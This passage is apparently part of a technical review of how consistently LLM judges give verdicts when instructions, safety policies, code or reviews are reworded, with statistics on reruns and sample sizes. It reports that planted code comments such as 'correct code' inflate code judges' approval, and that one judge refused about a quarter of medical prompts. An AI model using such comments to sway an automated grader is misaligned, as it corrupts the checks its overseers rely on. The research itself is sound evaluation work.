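Rescaling can also merge results that mean different things. *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) describes a tool that checks whether a program behaves as documented. The tool records what the program returns in a test, such as "the result equals 5", and asks GPT-3.5 whether the test is correct according to the documentation. It then asks about the inverted test, "the result does not equal 5". The two questions should get opposite answers, so a judge that gives the same definite answer to both contradicts itself.

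Each question gets n answers on each test. On the original test, "correct" counts as +1, "undecidable" as 0 and "incorrect" as −1. The inverted test reverses these signs. The total runs from −2n to 2n, and dividing it by 2n gives a score from −1 to 1. With five answers to each question on each test, very different sets of answers can produce a score of 0.

| Answers on the original test | Answers on the inverted test | Total | Score |
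|---|---|---|---|
| 5 "undecidable" | 5 "undecidable" | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 5 "correct" | 5 "correct" | 5 − 5 | 0 |
| 5 "incorrect" | 5 "incorrect" | −5 + 5 | 0 |

The judge in the first row answers each time that it cannot tell. In the other two rows, its answers contradict each other as completely as possible. Most of the 9,482 tests in the study scored exactly 0, and that score alone does not show which kind of answer produced it.

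Adding the two subtotals works well for the tool's own purpose, which is to find faulty tests. A judge that contradicts itself provides no evidence either way, so its answers should cancel. Low scores based on the original question alone were hardly better than chance at identifying faulty tests, but when both questions were used, lower scores went almost perfectly with a higher share of faulty tests. But anyone who wants to measure the judge's consistency has to keep the two subtotals separate and count the "undecidable" answers.

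### The Policy Invariance Score

The last example combines three measurements into one number. Weng and colleagues define their Policy Invariance Score for safety judges as

max(0, 1 − S × [0.4 × max(0, E) + 0.3 × (1 − R) + 0.3 × U]).

E is the excess flip rate when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. R is the share of flips that go from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should, in a label-changing control where a lenient policy replaces a strict one. U is the share of all flips under rewritten policies that are "unreasonable", meaning the item is clear-cut and the rewrite is equivalent. S is a scaling constant, set to 5.

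| Judge | E | U | Score with S = 5 | Score with S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 18% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8% | 31% | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 31% | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 43% | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6–26.6% | 29% | 0.03–0.41 | 0.81–0.88 |

R was at least 0.99 for every judge, so it hardly affects the scores. Gemini's score is a range because it often returned no readable verdict, and the worst case counts each of these failures as a flip.

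The scaling constant, S, creates most of the visible spread in scores. Weng and colleagues chose S = 5 so that the worst result would fall just above zero, and they describe the judges as differing by more than a factor of 20. With S = 1, the same measurements give 0.94 for the best judge and 0.81 for the worst, a factor of about 1.2. The judges' order stays the same, but labels such as "fragile", which they apply to scores from 0.4 to 0.6, depend on the constant. With S = 5, every judge whose weighted sum exceeds 0.2 gets exactly 0, so the score cannot rank them.

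The weights are a misleading guide to how much each part affects the score. E has the largest weight but is usually a few percent, while U is between 18% and 43%. U accounts for about 87% of the deduction for Claude Haiku 4.5 and all of it for GPT-5.6-sol. Weng and colleagues say that the weights reflect their own view of how serious each failure is. They tried 2,000 random sets of weights on the first four judges they tested. GPT-5.4-mini came first almost every time, but the order of DeepSeek and Gemini depended on the weights and on how they counted unreadable verdicts.

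The larger problem is that U is a share of flips rather than of verdicts. A judge that flips two verdicts in a thousand, both on clear items under equivalent rewrites, has a U of 1 and a score of 0. U also includes flips that would have occurred on a rerun. Three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, and for most judges about two-thirds of the items with the necessary labels were clear. If flips were spread evenly, U would be 3/5 × 2/3 = 40%, and a judge with no excess flips would score 0.40 whether it flipped 1% or 20% of its verdicts. GPT-5.6-sol's U of 31% is below that level, so it is weak evidence of a fault.

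Multiplying by 5 also magnifies any instability in U. When Weng and colleagues collected new data, DeepSeek's U fell from 43% to 29% and its score rose from 0.28 to 0.48, although its excess flip rate rose slightly. The provider may have changed the model in the meantime.

Setting negative values of E to zero matters less here. Without this rule, GPT-5.6-sol would score only about 0.016 higher. But if rewording has no effect on a judge, the rule still lets a chance positive estimate lower the judge's score without letting a chance negative one raise it. The average penalty grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, so a judge tested on fewer items tends to score slightly lower than an identical judge tested on more.

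## How many runs and how many pairs are needed?

In pair D of the worked example, the judge approves the original program in eight of ten runs and the mutant in four of ten. This difference does not establish that renaming the variables had any effect. If the renaming had no effect, the twelve approvals would be equally likely to fall on any of the twenty runs, and a split at least as uneven as eight and four would occur about 17% of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and its two-sided p-value is 0.17. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they report a difference. With eight approvals on the original, the mutant could have at most two approvals to meet that threshold (p = 0.02), since three gives p = 0.07.

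More runs could settle the question. If the tester ran each version twenty times and the approval rates stayed the same, the two versions would get 16 and 8 approvals, and the p-value would be about 0.02.

The standard error of the gap between two success rates measures the typical size of its chance error. For n runs on each version, it is

√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/n].

With rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the standard error of the gap is 0.20 for ten runs per version, 0.10 for forty and 0.05 for 160, so halving it takes four times as many runs. For ten runs, the usual 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side is only a rough guide. For pair D, it extends from 0.01 to 0.79, which just excludes zero, although the evidence is weak by Fisher's test. If a judge approves both versions about half the time, a tester needs roughly 770 runs on each to measure the gap to within 5 percentage points.

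### Chance error in an average

Few testers need that much precision for a single pair, because they usually want an average over many pairs. Even with unlimited runs, that average would still depend on which programs were chosen, because renaming may matter more for some programs than for others.

Let σ² be the variance of the true gaps between pairs, and let w be the average of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) over the pairs. For N pairs with n runs on each version, the variance of the mean signed gap is

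(σ² + w/n)/N.

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding pairs shrinks both. The quantity w is also the rerun disagreement averaged over the two versions, so a tester who has measured that baseline already has an estimate of w.

Suppose the true gaps have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (σ² = 0.04) and the rerun disagreement is 0.30, close to its value in the worked example. Testing 100 pairs with ten runs per version takes 2,000 calls and gives a standard error of 2.6 points. Another 2,000 calls on the same pairs would lower the error to 2.3 points, but further runs could never bring it below 2.0. Using the extra 2,000 calls to test 100 new pairs instead would lower it to 1.9 points, and adding more pairs would keep reducing it.

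The tester can also divide the original 2,000 calls differently. The table shows the standard errors of the mean gap and of the corrected mean squared gap, which is the excess flip rate when the tester reruns both versions.

| Pairs | Runs per version | Error of the mean gap | Error of the mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.8 points | cannot be estimated |
| 500 | 2 | 1.9 points | 0.014 |
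| 200 | 5 | 2.2 points | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 points | 0.010 |
| 50 | 20 | 3.3 points | 0.011 |
| 20 | 50 | 4.8 points | 0.015 |

The last column assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero and that all pairs are equally noisy. For the mean gap, one run per version on as many pairs as possible is best. For the squared gap, about five to twenty runs per version give the most precise estimate here, because squaring magnifies the noise when there are few runs.

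These comparisons treat new pairs as free, but someone has to write each mutant and check that it is equivalent. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of runs when items have a cost. Adapted to pairs, where each extra run takes two calls, their formula for the mean gap is

n = √[(w/σ²) × (cost of a pair)/(cost of two calls)].

If making and checking a pair costs as much as fifty calls, the best choice in this example is about 14 runs per version.

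If the tester cares only about the pairs already in the test, such as a company's own fixed set of policies, the choice of pairs adds no uncertainty and the variance is w/(Nn). With 100 pairs and ten runs, the standard error falls from 2.6 to 1.7 points, and further runs keep reducing it.

### How large the two parts are in practice

Zhou, Wen and colleagues had 16 models solve 99 recent programming problems, with five attempts per problem under each of two prompts. Unlimited reruns would narrow the interval around a model's score by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. Reruns help little because, on average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

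Those figures describe one model's score. A consistency test compares two versions of the same item, so an item that is hard in both versions adds little to the difference between them. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) studied a similar comparison, between two models answering the same questions, and found that variation between runs usually contributed more to the uncertainty of the difference than the choice of questions did.

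Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 percentage points if the analysis ignores that both models faced the same problems. Either comparing the models problem by problem or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

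Comparing a judge's outputs on original and mutated inputs has the same paired structure, so reruns should reduce the noise in a consistency score more than the single-model results suggest. But neither study tested judges, and whether runs or questions add more noise depends on how random the outputs are. On a code-reasoning test, Wang found that variation between runs added more noise than the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2.

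Ayyagari tested judges with the temperature set to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ten models on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, giving nine pairs of adjacent models. The choice of prompts alone left the order uncertain in six pairs, and variation between the judge's runs alone left it uncertain in three. Both sources together also left six pairs uncertain, so a perfectly repeatable judge would have resolved no more of the ranking.

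The choice of judges can matter more than either source. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges assess 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 44% of the variance of the benchmark average. Noise between repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%, because it averages out over many calls. Testers who want to draw conclusions about judges in general should therefore add judges before adding runs.

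Messing also compared ways to allocate a fixed budget of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the calls for more questions and then for more wordings.

### Why one run per wording gives only an upper bound

The drawback of one run per version is that the tester can't tell how much of the variation comes from the wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and similar changes to standard test questions, and ran each model once on each version. They split the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. The versions accounted for up to half of the variance.

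The share of variance attributed to wording includes ordinary variation between runs. If a model were right 80% of the time on every question, whatever the wording, this method would attribute nearly all the variance to wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

### How noisy judges are on identical inputs

The number of runs needed depends on how often reruns disagree, which varies greatly between judges and items. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single run matched the verdict from fifty runs 86.6% of the time, a majority of three runs about 90%, and a majority of eleven 95%.

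Those averages combine very different questions. For the 14 steadier questions, a majority vote over three runs was enough for a 95% match. For the 15 less steady questions, a majority vote over 15 runs reached only 90%, and even 50 runs fell short of 95%.

Ayyagari ran four newer judges ten times each and found that the rate of disagreement between two runs varied about fortyfold across judges. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed in 0.13% of comparisons, against 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of paired answers, the rates were 0.24% and 9.71%. A number of runs that suits one judge may therefore be too many or too few for another, even when both come from the same company.

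Both papers use the term "flip rate", but Yagubyan counts the runs outside the majority, while Ayyagari counts disagreements between two runs. Yagubyan found that an average of 13.6% of runs fell outside the majority. For a question with two possible verdicts and that share of minority runs, two runs disagree 2 × 0.136 × 0.864 = 23.5% of the time. Only Ayyagari's measure is the rerun disagreement used in the variance formula.

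Most of the noise comes from a few items. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The disagreement rate on these unstable items was similar for all four judges, which differed mainly in how many items had inconsistent verdicts. A pilot with only a few items could easily miss the unstable ones and make a judge look more repeatable than it is.

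Repeated calls also provide new information only if the provider generates a new response each time. Ayyagari took no steps to prevent the provider from reusing stored responses, and notes that this could make the measured disagreement too low.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same verdict

The randomness setting is usually called temperature. At a temperature of 0, a model should always choose the most probable next token, which removes most of the noise. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used a judge to score 30 responses five times each. The standard deviation of a response's scores averaged 0.07 at a temperature of 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0.

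Some noise remains at temperature 0 because computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. Providers process many users' requests together, and the order of the calculations can depend on which requests share a batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical change can change which one the model picks. When a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, one different word can lead to a different argument. Ayyagari considers such effects the likely cause of the disagreement at temperature 0, but did not test them separately.

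*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that safety judges also changed their votes at temperature 0. It attributes these changes partly to the software that runs the model, but notes that they occur when the judge rates the two options almost equally. An unstable verdict may therefore mean that the options are about equally safe. The paper recommends repeating the runs and averaging the results.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined open-source safety-evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute that never set the judge's temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. Over twenty identical runs, disagreement on a borderline item reached about 50%. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still switched between pass and fail, even when Tamba restricted the model to its single most probable token at each step.

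These items were borderline, so most items would probably switch less often. But a verdict that decides whether a company releases a model may depend on such items. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also no longer support the setting.

As Messing points out, always choosing the most probable token produces a single, repeatable verdict even when the probabilities are nearly equal. If a rewrite lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, a judge that answers with one word switches from always saying "yes" to always saying "no". Majority voting exaggerates small changes in the same way. A tester should therefore run the judge at the temperature it will have in actual use.

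### Intervals that resample whole pairs

When a judge approves the same easy program ten times, a tester learns little about how it would treat other programs. It is therefore a mistake, and a common one, to treat every run as a separate piece of evidence. Ten runs on each version of 100 pairs produce 2,000 verdicts, but the sample is still only 100 pairs.

Zhou and colleagues found that, for their coding scores, intervals calculated as if all the runs were independent were about half as wide as they should have been for conclusions about new problems. In simulations, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true average only 60% to 72% of the time.

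The usual solution is a bootstrap that resamples whole pairs. The tester draws N pairs at random from the N available, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each pair's runs. The tester then recomputes the score and repeats the process, for example 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. If one original has several mutants, the tester should draw all of its pairs as a group, because an unusual original can affect all of them.

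In the worked example, the mean signed gap is 0 and this procedure gives an interval from −24 to +24 percentage points, so five programs are too few to rule out a sizeable average effect in either direction. The interval is probably too narrow, because a bootstrap is unreliable with so few pairs.

Bellibatlu and colleagues resample whole items because, when their judges choose between two answers, each item appears twice, once in each order. Treating the two verdicts as independent would understate the uncertainty. Resampling items shows how much the result might change with other items, but not with other wordings. To estimate that, a tester would need to resample the instruction pairs, and each task has only ten, which is a small number to generalise from.

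### What a test could have detected

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a test has a good chance of finding, usually 80%. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate it as

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

The 1.96 sets the threshold for a significant result, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it. With the budget above, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 7.4 points. If renaming lowered the judge's average approval rate by 3 points, the test would probably miss it.

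A tester can use the same formula to choose the number of pairs. To detect a mean gap of size d, the test needs about

N = 7.84 × (σ² + w/n)/d²

pairs, where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. With ten runs per version and the same values of σ² and w, detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 220 pairs, and a gap of 2 points takes nearly 1,400. For a single pair, detecting a fall in the success rate from 0.8 to 0.6 takes about 80 runs on each version. A small pilot with at least two runs per version can supply the estimates of σ² and w.

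Bellibatlu and colleagues also apply the minimum detectable effect to finished results. They call an estimate below its own minimum detectable effect "uninformative rather than null", which describes 36 of their 87 interpretable results. The label is a useful warning, but it is too harsh for some of these results. When they asked `gemini-3.7-flash` whether statements were accurate, rewording reduced agreement by 0.016, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.032. This interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.020, so the result counts as uninformative even though the interval excludes zero. Once the data have been collected, the interval is a better guide than the minimum detectable effect.

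The interval also shows whether a result supports a claim of stability. It does if the whole interval lies below the largest loss that the tester would consider negligible, which Bellibatlu and colleagues set at 0.02. When `deepseek-v4-flash-ds` chose the better of two responses, its estimated loss was exactly zero, but the interval ran from −0.038 to 0.038, so the true loss could still exceed the limit. When `deepseek-v4-pro` chose the more relevant of two passages, the interval ran from −0.022 to 0.004, which is good evidence that rewording causes a loss of less than 0.02.

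## How much do judges' verdicts change under equivalent rewriting?

Two studies measure how often rewording an instruction or policy changes a judge's verdict, beyond the changes that reruns alone would produce. In both, this excess averaged a few percent of two-way verdicts. Ratings on a five-point scale changed much more often. Studies that rewrite the item being judged report some larger effects, but most don't measure this excess.

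### Rewritten instructions

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items that people had already labelled. The judges decided whether 250 statements were accurate, rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant passage in 250 pairs, and picked the better response in 130 pairs. They judged each pair in both orders. Each judge ran twice on each of two wordings, and all but one ran at a temperature of 0.

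The table shows how much less the judges' verdicts agreed when the wording changed than when the same input was rerun. It leaves out the 11 results that the researchers' 0.90 rule excludes.

| Task | Judges | Mean loss | Standard error, judges separate | Standard error, grouped by vendor | Results below their own minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0 |
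| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 10 |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 13 |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 13 |

About 18 more of every hundred coherence ratings changed after rewording than after a rerun. For the other three tasks, the difference was between three and six per hundred.

All four means are above 0.02, the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider important. Whether the study can rule out a true mean below 0.02 depends on how many of its judges are independent. The 25 judges come from only eight vendors, and seven of the judges are Qwen models. Models from one vendor often share training data and methods, so they may be sensitive to the same changes in wording. Counting the 8-billion, 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 as three independent judges would make the average look more certain than it is. Bellibatlu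 and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that nine leading judges from seven model families provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

The standard errors are calculated with the vendor, not the individual judge, as the independent unit. The mean loss for preference is 0.025 above the threshold of 0.02. That is three standard errors if every judge counts separately, but only about two if judges from the same vendor count as a group. With seven vendors, the p-value is 0.042, which is not significant after correcting for testing four tasks. Relevance is only 1.4 standard errors above the threshold and also fails. Coherence and factuality, at about six and three standard errors, still pass. The study therefore has good evidence of an important loss on coherence and factuality. The loss on preference and relevance is probably real but could be smaller than 0.02.

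Without this grouping, an earlier version of *JudgeSense* concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. It tested only three judges, all from Anthropic, and they were similar, so the choice seemed unimportant. With 25 judges, the losses on coherence range from 0.062 for `gemini-3.7-flash` to 0.332 for `llama3-8b`, and Bellibatlu and colleagues have withdrawn the claim.

Thirty-six results fall below their own minimum detectable effect. They make up more than half of the results on preference and relevance, and none are for coherence. A reader choosing between two judges for preference or relevance would need more items.

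Most of the large effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale. Merging ratings of 4 and 5 into one category and ratings of 1 to 3 into another reduced the mean loss from 0.181 to 0.074. That is still the largest loss of the four, but it is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality instead of three times. A different cutoff would give a different figure, and anyone using the five-point ratings should still expect the larger loss.

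The study includes no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other vendors. The score also leaves out refusals, so it doesn't count a rewording that turns a verdict into a refusal. Claude Sonnet refused about a quarter of the relevance prompts, which came from a medical collection, while most judges refused none.

### Rewritten safety policies

Weng and colleagues kept each recording of an agent's actions the same and rewrote the policy the judge had to apply. They took 500 recordings from two safety benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged all of them, and the other judges had between 200 and 245 usable recordings each. Each judge ran three times with the original policy and once with each of five rewrites. Annotators confirmed that three of the rewrites kept the policy's meaning. Of these three, one changed the sentence structure, one used synonyms, and one moved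 exceptions to the front.

| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions first | All three | Rerun disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

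All columns except the last show excess flip rates, the percentage of verdicts flipped by equivalent rewrites beyond the rate for reruns. Changes in sentence structure gave Gemini an excess of 10.4%, which is higher than the maximum of 9.1% that Weng and colleagues state. Their figure is DeepSeek's result for moved exceptions. Moving exceptions had the largest effect of any rewrite for only two of the three judges with a significant overall excess, although Weng and colleagues call the position of exceptions a universal weakness.

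In one of DeepSeek's flips, an agent had republished copyrighted public-health content, and the human labels called its behaviour safe. DeepSeek also called it safe in all three runs with the original policy and in the run with changed sentence structure. When the policy was rewritten with synonyms or with the exception first, DeepSeek called the behaviour unsafe because the agent had not checked that it was allowed to use the material. The wording seems to have affected which rule the judge applied, but each rewrite was run only once, so chance could also explain this case.

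In the study's label-changing control, judges were instructed to answer "unsafe" when in doubt under the strict policy and to lean towards "safe" under the lenient one. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 71% of DeepSeek's, the lowest and highest rates among the five judges. Of the 516 flips across all five, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". Disagreement between reruns would produce flips in both directions, so it can explain very few of these.

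In tests by Weng and colleagues, judges responded far more to real changes in policy than to meaningless ones, although they also responded to some changes they should have ignored. DeepSeek changed 71% of its verdicts when the policy became lenient, and 9.1% beyond reruns under the equivalent rewrite that affected it most. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures are 32% and 6.4%. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react with "comparable strength" to both kinds of change and can't tell them apart.

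Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of flips were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear-cut recordings under equivalent rewrites. A recording is clear-cut if its two human labels in ASSEBench, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard, match. Moving exceptions to the front may change a policy's emphasis, so Weng and colleagues repeated the calculation without that rewrite and got a range of 15% to 34%.

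These shares include flips that a rerun would have produced. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale judge in the study, changed its verdict in about 5.5% of comparisons after an equivalent rewrite and in 6.3% between reruns, so run-to-run variation could account for all of its unreasonable flips. Its 31% share is therefore weak evidence for Weng and colleagues' view that greater capability does not remove the problem. Someone using this judge would probably gain more from running it repeatedly than from rewording the policy.

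The evidence is better for the other four judges, because the study also gives their excess flip rates for clear-cut recordings alone. These are 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all significantly above zero. So some verdicts depend on wording even when the recording is clear-cut.

A judge's excess flip rate also depends on the policy, so a rate measured under one policy is a poor guide to how the judge will behave under another. Weng and colleagues wrote a second base policy and tested the four smaller judges on 150 recordings. GPT-5.4-mini, which had the lowest excess flip rate of the four under the first policy, now had the highest, at 6.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. On a third benchmark, which used the first policy, the rates ranged from −0.9% to 3.0%. When the researchers later repeated the original test, Gemini's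 rate fell from 7.6% to 3.2%. Only DeepSeek's rate stayed within a narrow range, from 3.0% to 4.3%.

### Rewritten code

Moon and colleagues studied judges that decide whether a program is correct. They chose 200 beginner contest problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each problem. They made six changes that don't affect what a program does. Four of these each added a comment, which said that the code was correct, that an expert had written it, or that a beginner had written it, or described the wrong task. Of the other two, one renamed the variables and one added a function that the program never uses.

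Comments had the largest effects. A comment describing the wrong task lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%, the 26.7-point drop that the paper highlights. In Python, a comment with the words "correct code" raised Llama 3.1 70B's approval rate from 49.0% to 83.3% for correct programs and from 16.5% to 41.9% for incorrect ones. Anyone who submits code to such a judge can easily add a comment like this.

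Renaming variables changed accuracy by an average of 4.3 points in either direction, and in 80% of cases it made the judge more likely to approve. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, random one-letter names made approval less likely, but random names of two or more letters made it more likely, and longer names had a larger effect. Adding enough unused code also made approval more likely. Eight unused functions raised Gemini's approval rate for incorrect Python programs from 36.5% to about 53%.

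Moon and colleagues ran the commercial models three times at a temperature of 0 and averaged the results. They ran the open models once, since these give the same output every time. They did not subtract the disagreement between reruns. They didn't need to for a net change in accuracy, because random flips are equally likely to raise or lower the approval rate.

Averaging the sizes of accuracy changes while ignoring their direction can make an edit appear to bias judges when it doesn't. Suppose an edit changes 20% of verdicts, with each change equally likely to go in either direction. With 200 programs, the two directions rarely balance exactly, and the average absolute change in accuracy would be about 2.5 points. Adding one unused function had an average effect of 3.1 points, with no clear direction. Most of that effect could come from verdicts changing both ways, without any general bias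 for or against longer code.

Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict made its accuracy somewhat less sensitive to the edits. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, the average change in accuracy fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on incorrect ones. But overall accuracy on the unedited programs fell from 71.6% to about 67%.

These judges are now old, and newer work only partly shows how current judges would behave. Spiess and colleagues tested models on predicting a program's output, which is related to judging but not the same task. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped sharply when they renamed variables, and also when they made other equivalent changes. Most of the other models lost much less from renaming, and the average drop across all models was only 4.3 points. So a recent and very capable model can still depend heavily on familiar variable names, but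 most of those tested did not show such a large effect.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests three judges. It leaves the code identical and attaches misleading text to one of the candidates in the prompt, such as a long note defending it or a confident explanation with a subtle error. Keeping this text outside the code makes it easier to check that the code has not changed. The judges include a small model specialised in code and a general model of similar size from the same family. Comparing these two can show whether training on code makes a judge harder to mislead.

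### Rewritten peer reviews

Reviewers of scientific papers now use language models to polish their reviews, and other models score the quality of those reviews. *Judging a Review by its Cover* tests whether the polish changes the scores. It uses 674 human reviews from two machine-learning conferences and 4,044 rewrites of them that were meant to preserve every judgement and argument. GPT-5-mini scored the originals and rewrites on 29 metrics, such as depth, fairness and the number of insights, taken from four earlier papers.

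In the study, a metric is sensitive if the rewrites get systematically higher or lower scores than the originals, and robust if the average change is clearly smaller than a fifth of the standard deviation of the individual changes. Of the 29 metrics, 23 were sensitive and seven were robust. One was both, because its change was detectable but very small. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 24 of the 29 metrics got the same classification.

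Scores changed in both directions. On one set of metrics, rewrites scored 0.38 points higher for comprehensiveness on a five-point scale and 5.6 points higher overall on a scale of 0 to 100. On another set, which compares each review with a human-written one, rewrites scored 1.2 points lower for analytical depth on a scale of 1 to 10. The study suggests that rewriting may make a review look less like the human reference, in which case the same rewrite could look better or worse depending on the metric.

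The seven robust metrics mostly concern specific content, such as criticisms or comments on a paper's methods, and they are robust only on average. When reviews were rewritten, the number of insights the judge found fell by an average of 0.36, but the changes had a standard deviation of 5.3, so a single review could easily gain or lose five insights.

The study reports no repeated runs, so some of that spread may be ordinary variation between runs. This noise does not bias the average change, but it makes a metric easier to call robust, because the test's margin widens with the metric's standard deviation. The tests also treat all 4,044 pairs as independent, although each original has about six rewrites.

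### Test suites with many kinds of rewrite

The *Judge Reliability Harness* is software that generates rewritten items and scores a judge on them. Dev and colleagues used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, with about ten texts per test. The score is the share of verdicts that match an expected label, not the share that stay the same after rewriting. The harness also scores the judge on exact duplicates of the originals, to show whether accuracy falls when the text changes.

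| Version of the text | Student essays, rated 1 to 6 | HarmBench, harmful content | FORTRESS, security risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changes (three kinds) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |
| Changed to reverse the correct label | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

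Accuracies here are averages over the four judges. On the essays, the judges were less accurate on exact duplicates than on most of the rewrites, so rewriting can't be the main reason for their low scores. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does. The HarmBench results fit this, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 26 points and layout changes lowered it by at most 11. With ten texts, one verdict changes a judge's score by ten points, so neither pattern is well established.

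The last row is a control in which the edits change the correct label. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the new correct label only half the time. They may have missed some real changes, but some of the altered texts may also have been faulty, since a language model wrote them. A fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, tested only label-changing edits, made to recordings of agents. The judges recognised between 69% and 88% of the recordings with an added violation.

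The *Judge Reliability Harness* applies the same kinds of rewrite to every judge. This can be a mistake, because layout should not affect a judge of factual accuracy but may matter to a judge of professionalism. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) had an AI agent read each judge's instructions and invent suitable tests. They tried this on judges of faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. The agent proposed 133 groups of tests. Of these, 77 passed automated checks, and 31 of the 77 exposed at least one fault. The harness, using the same model to write its texts, produced 21 valid groups, of which 10 exposed a fault.

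The automated search found three times as many groups that exposed a fault as the older harness did, mainly because it tried more groups. A smaller share of its valid groups exposed a fault (40%, compared with 48% for the older harness). But it found faults in the judges of professionalism and toxicity, where the older harness found none. Its pass rates for faithfulness also ranked 11 judge models in a similar order to a benchmark with human labels (a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the older harness).

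Some tests make a change that should affect the score, so the 31 groups are not a count of failures under equivalent rewriting. In one test, the agent adds a belittling sentence to a neutral text, and the toxicity score should not fall. Random variation could also explain some of the faults, because each judge ran only once on each text and one failure among up to ten cases counted as a fault. If random variation caused a failure in 5% of cases, about 40% of groups with ten cases would appear to have a fault. The toxicity test allows for small random differences, which should make this less common, but without reruns we can't tell by how much.

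### Which figures can be compared

| Study | Rewritten text | Runs per version | Rerun disagreement subtracted | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Instruction | 2 | Yes | Loss of agreement |
| Weng and colleagues | Policy | 3 on the original, 1 on each mutant | Yes | Excess flip rate |
| Moon and colleagues | Code | 3 for commercial models, 1 for open ones | No | Net change in accuracy |
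| *Judging a Review by its Cover* | Peer review | No repeats reported | No | Mean change in score |
| Dev and colleagues | Response or essay | Duplicates of the original only | No | Accuracy |
| Ludwick and Hsiao | Text being scored | 1 | No | Groups of tests with a fault |

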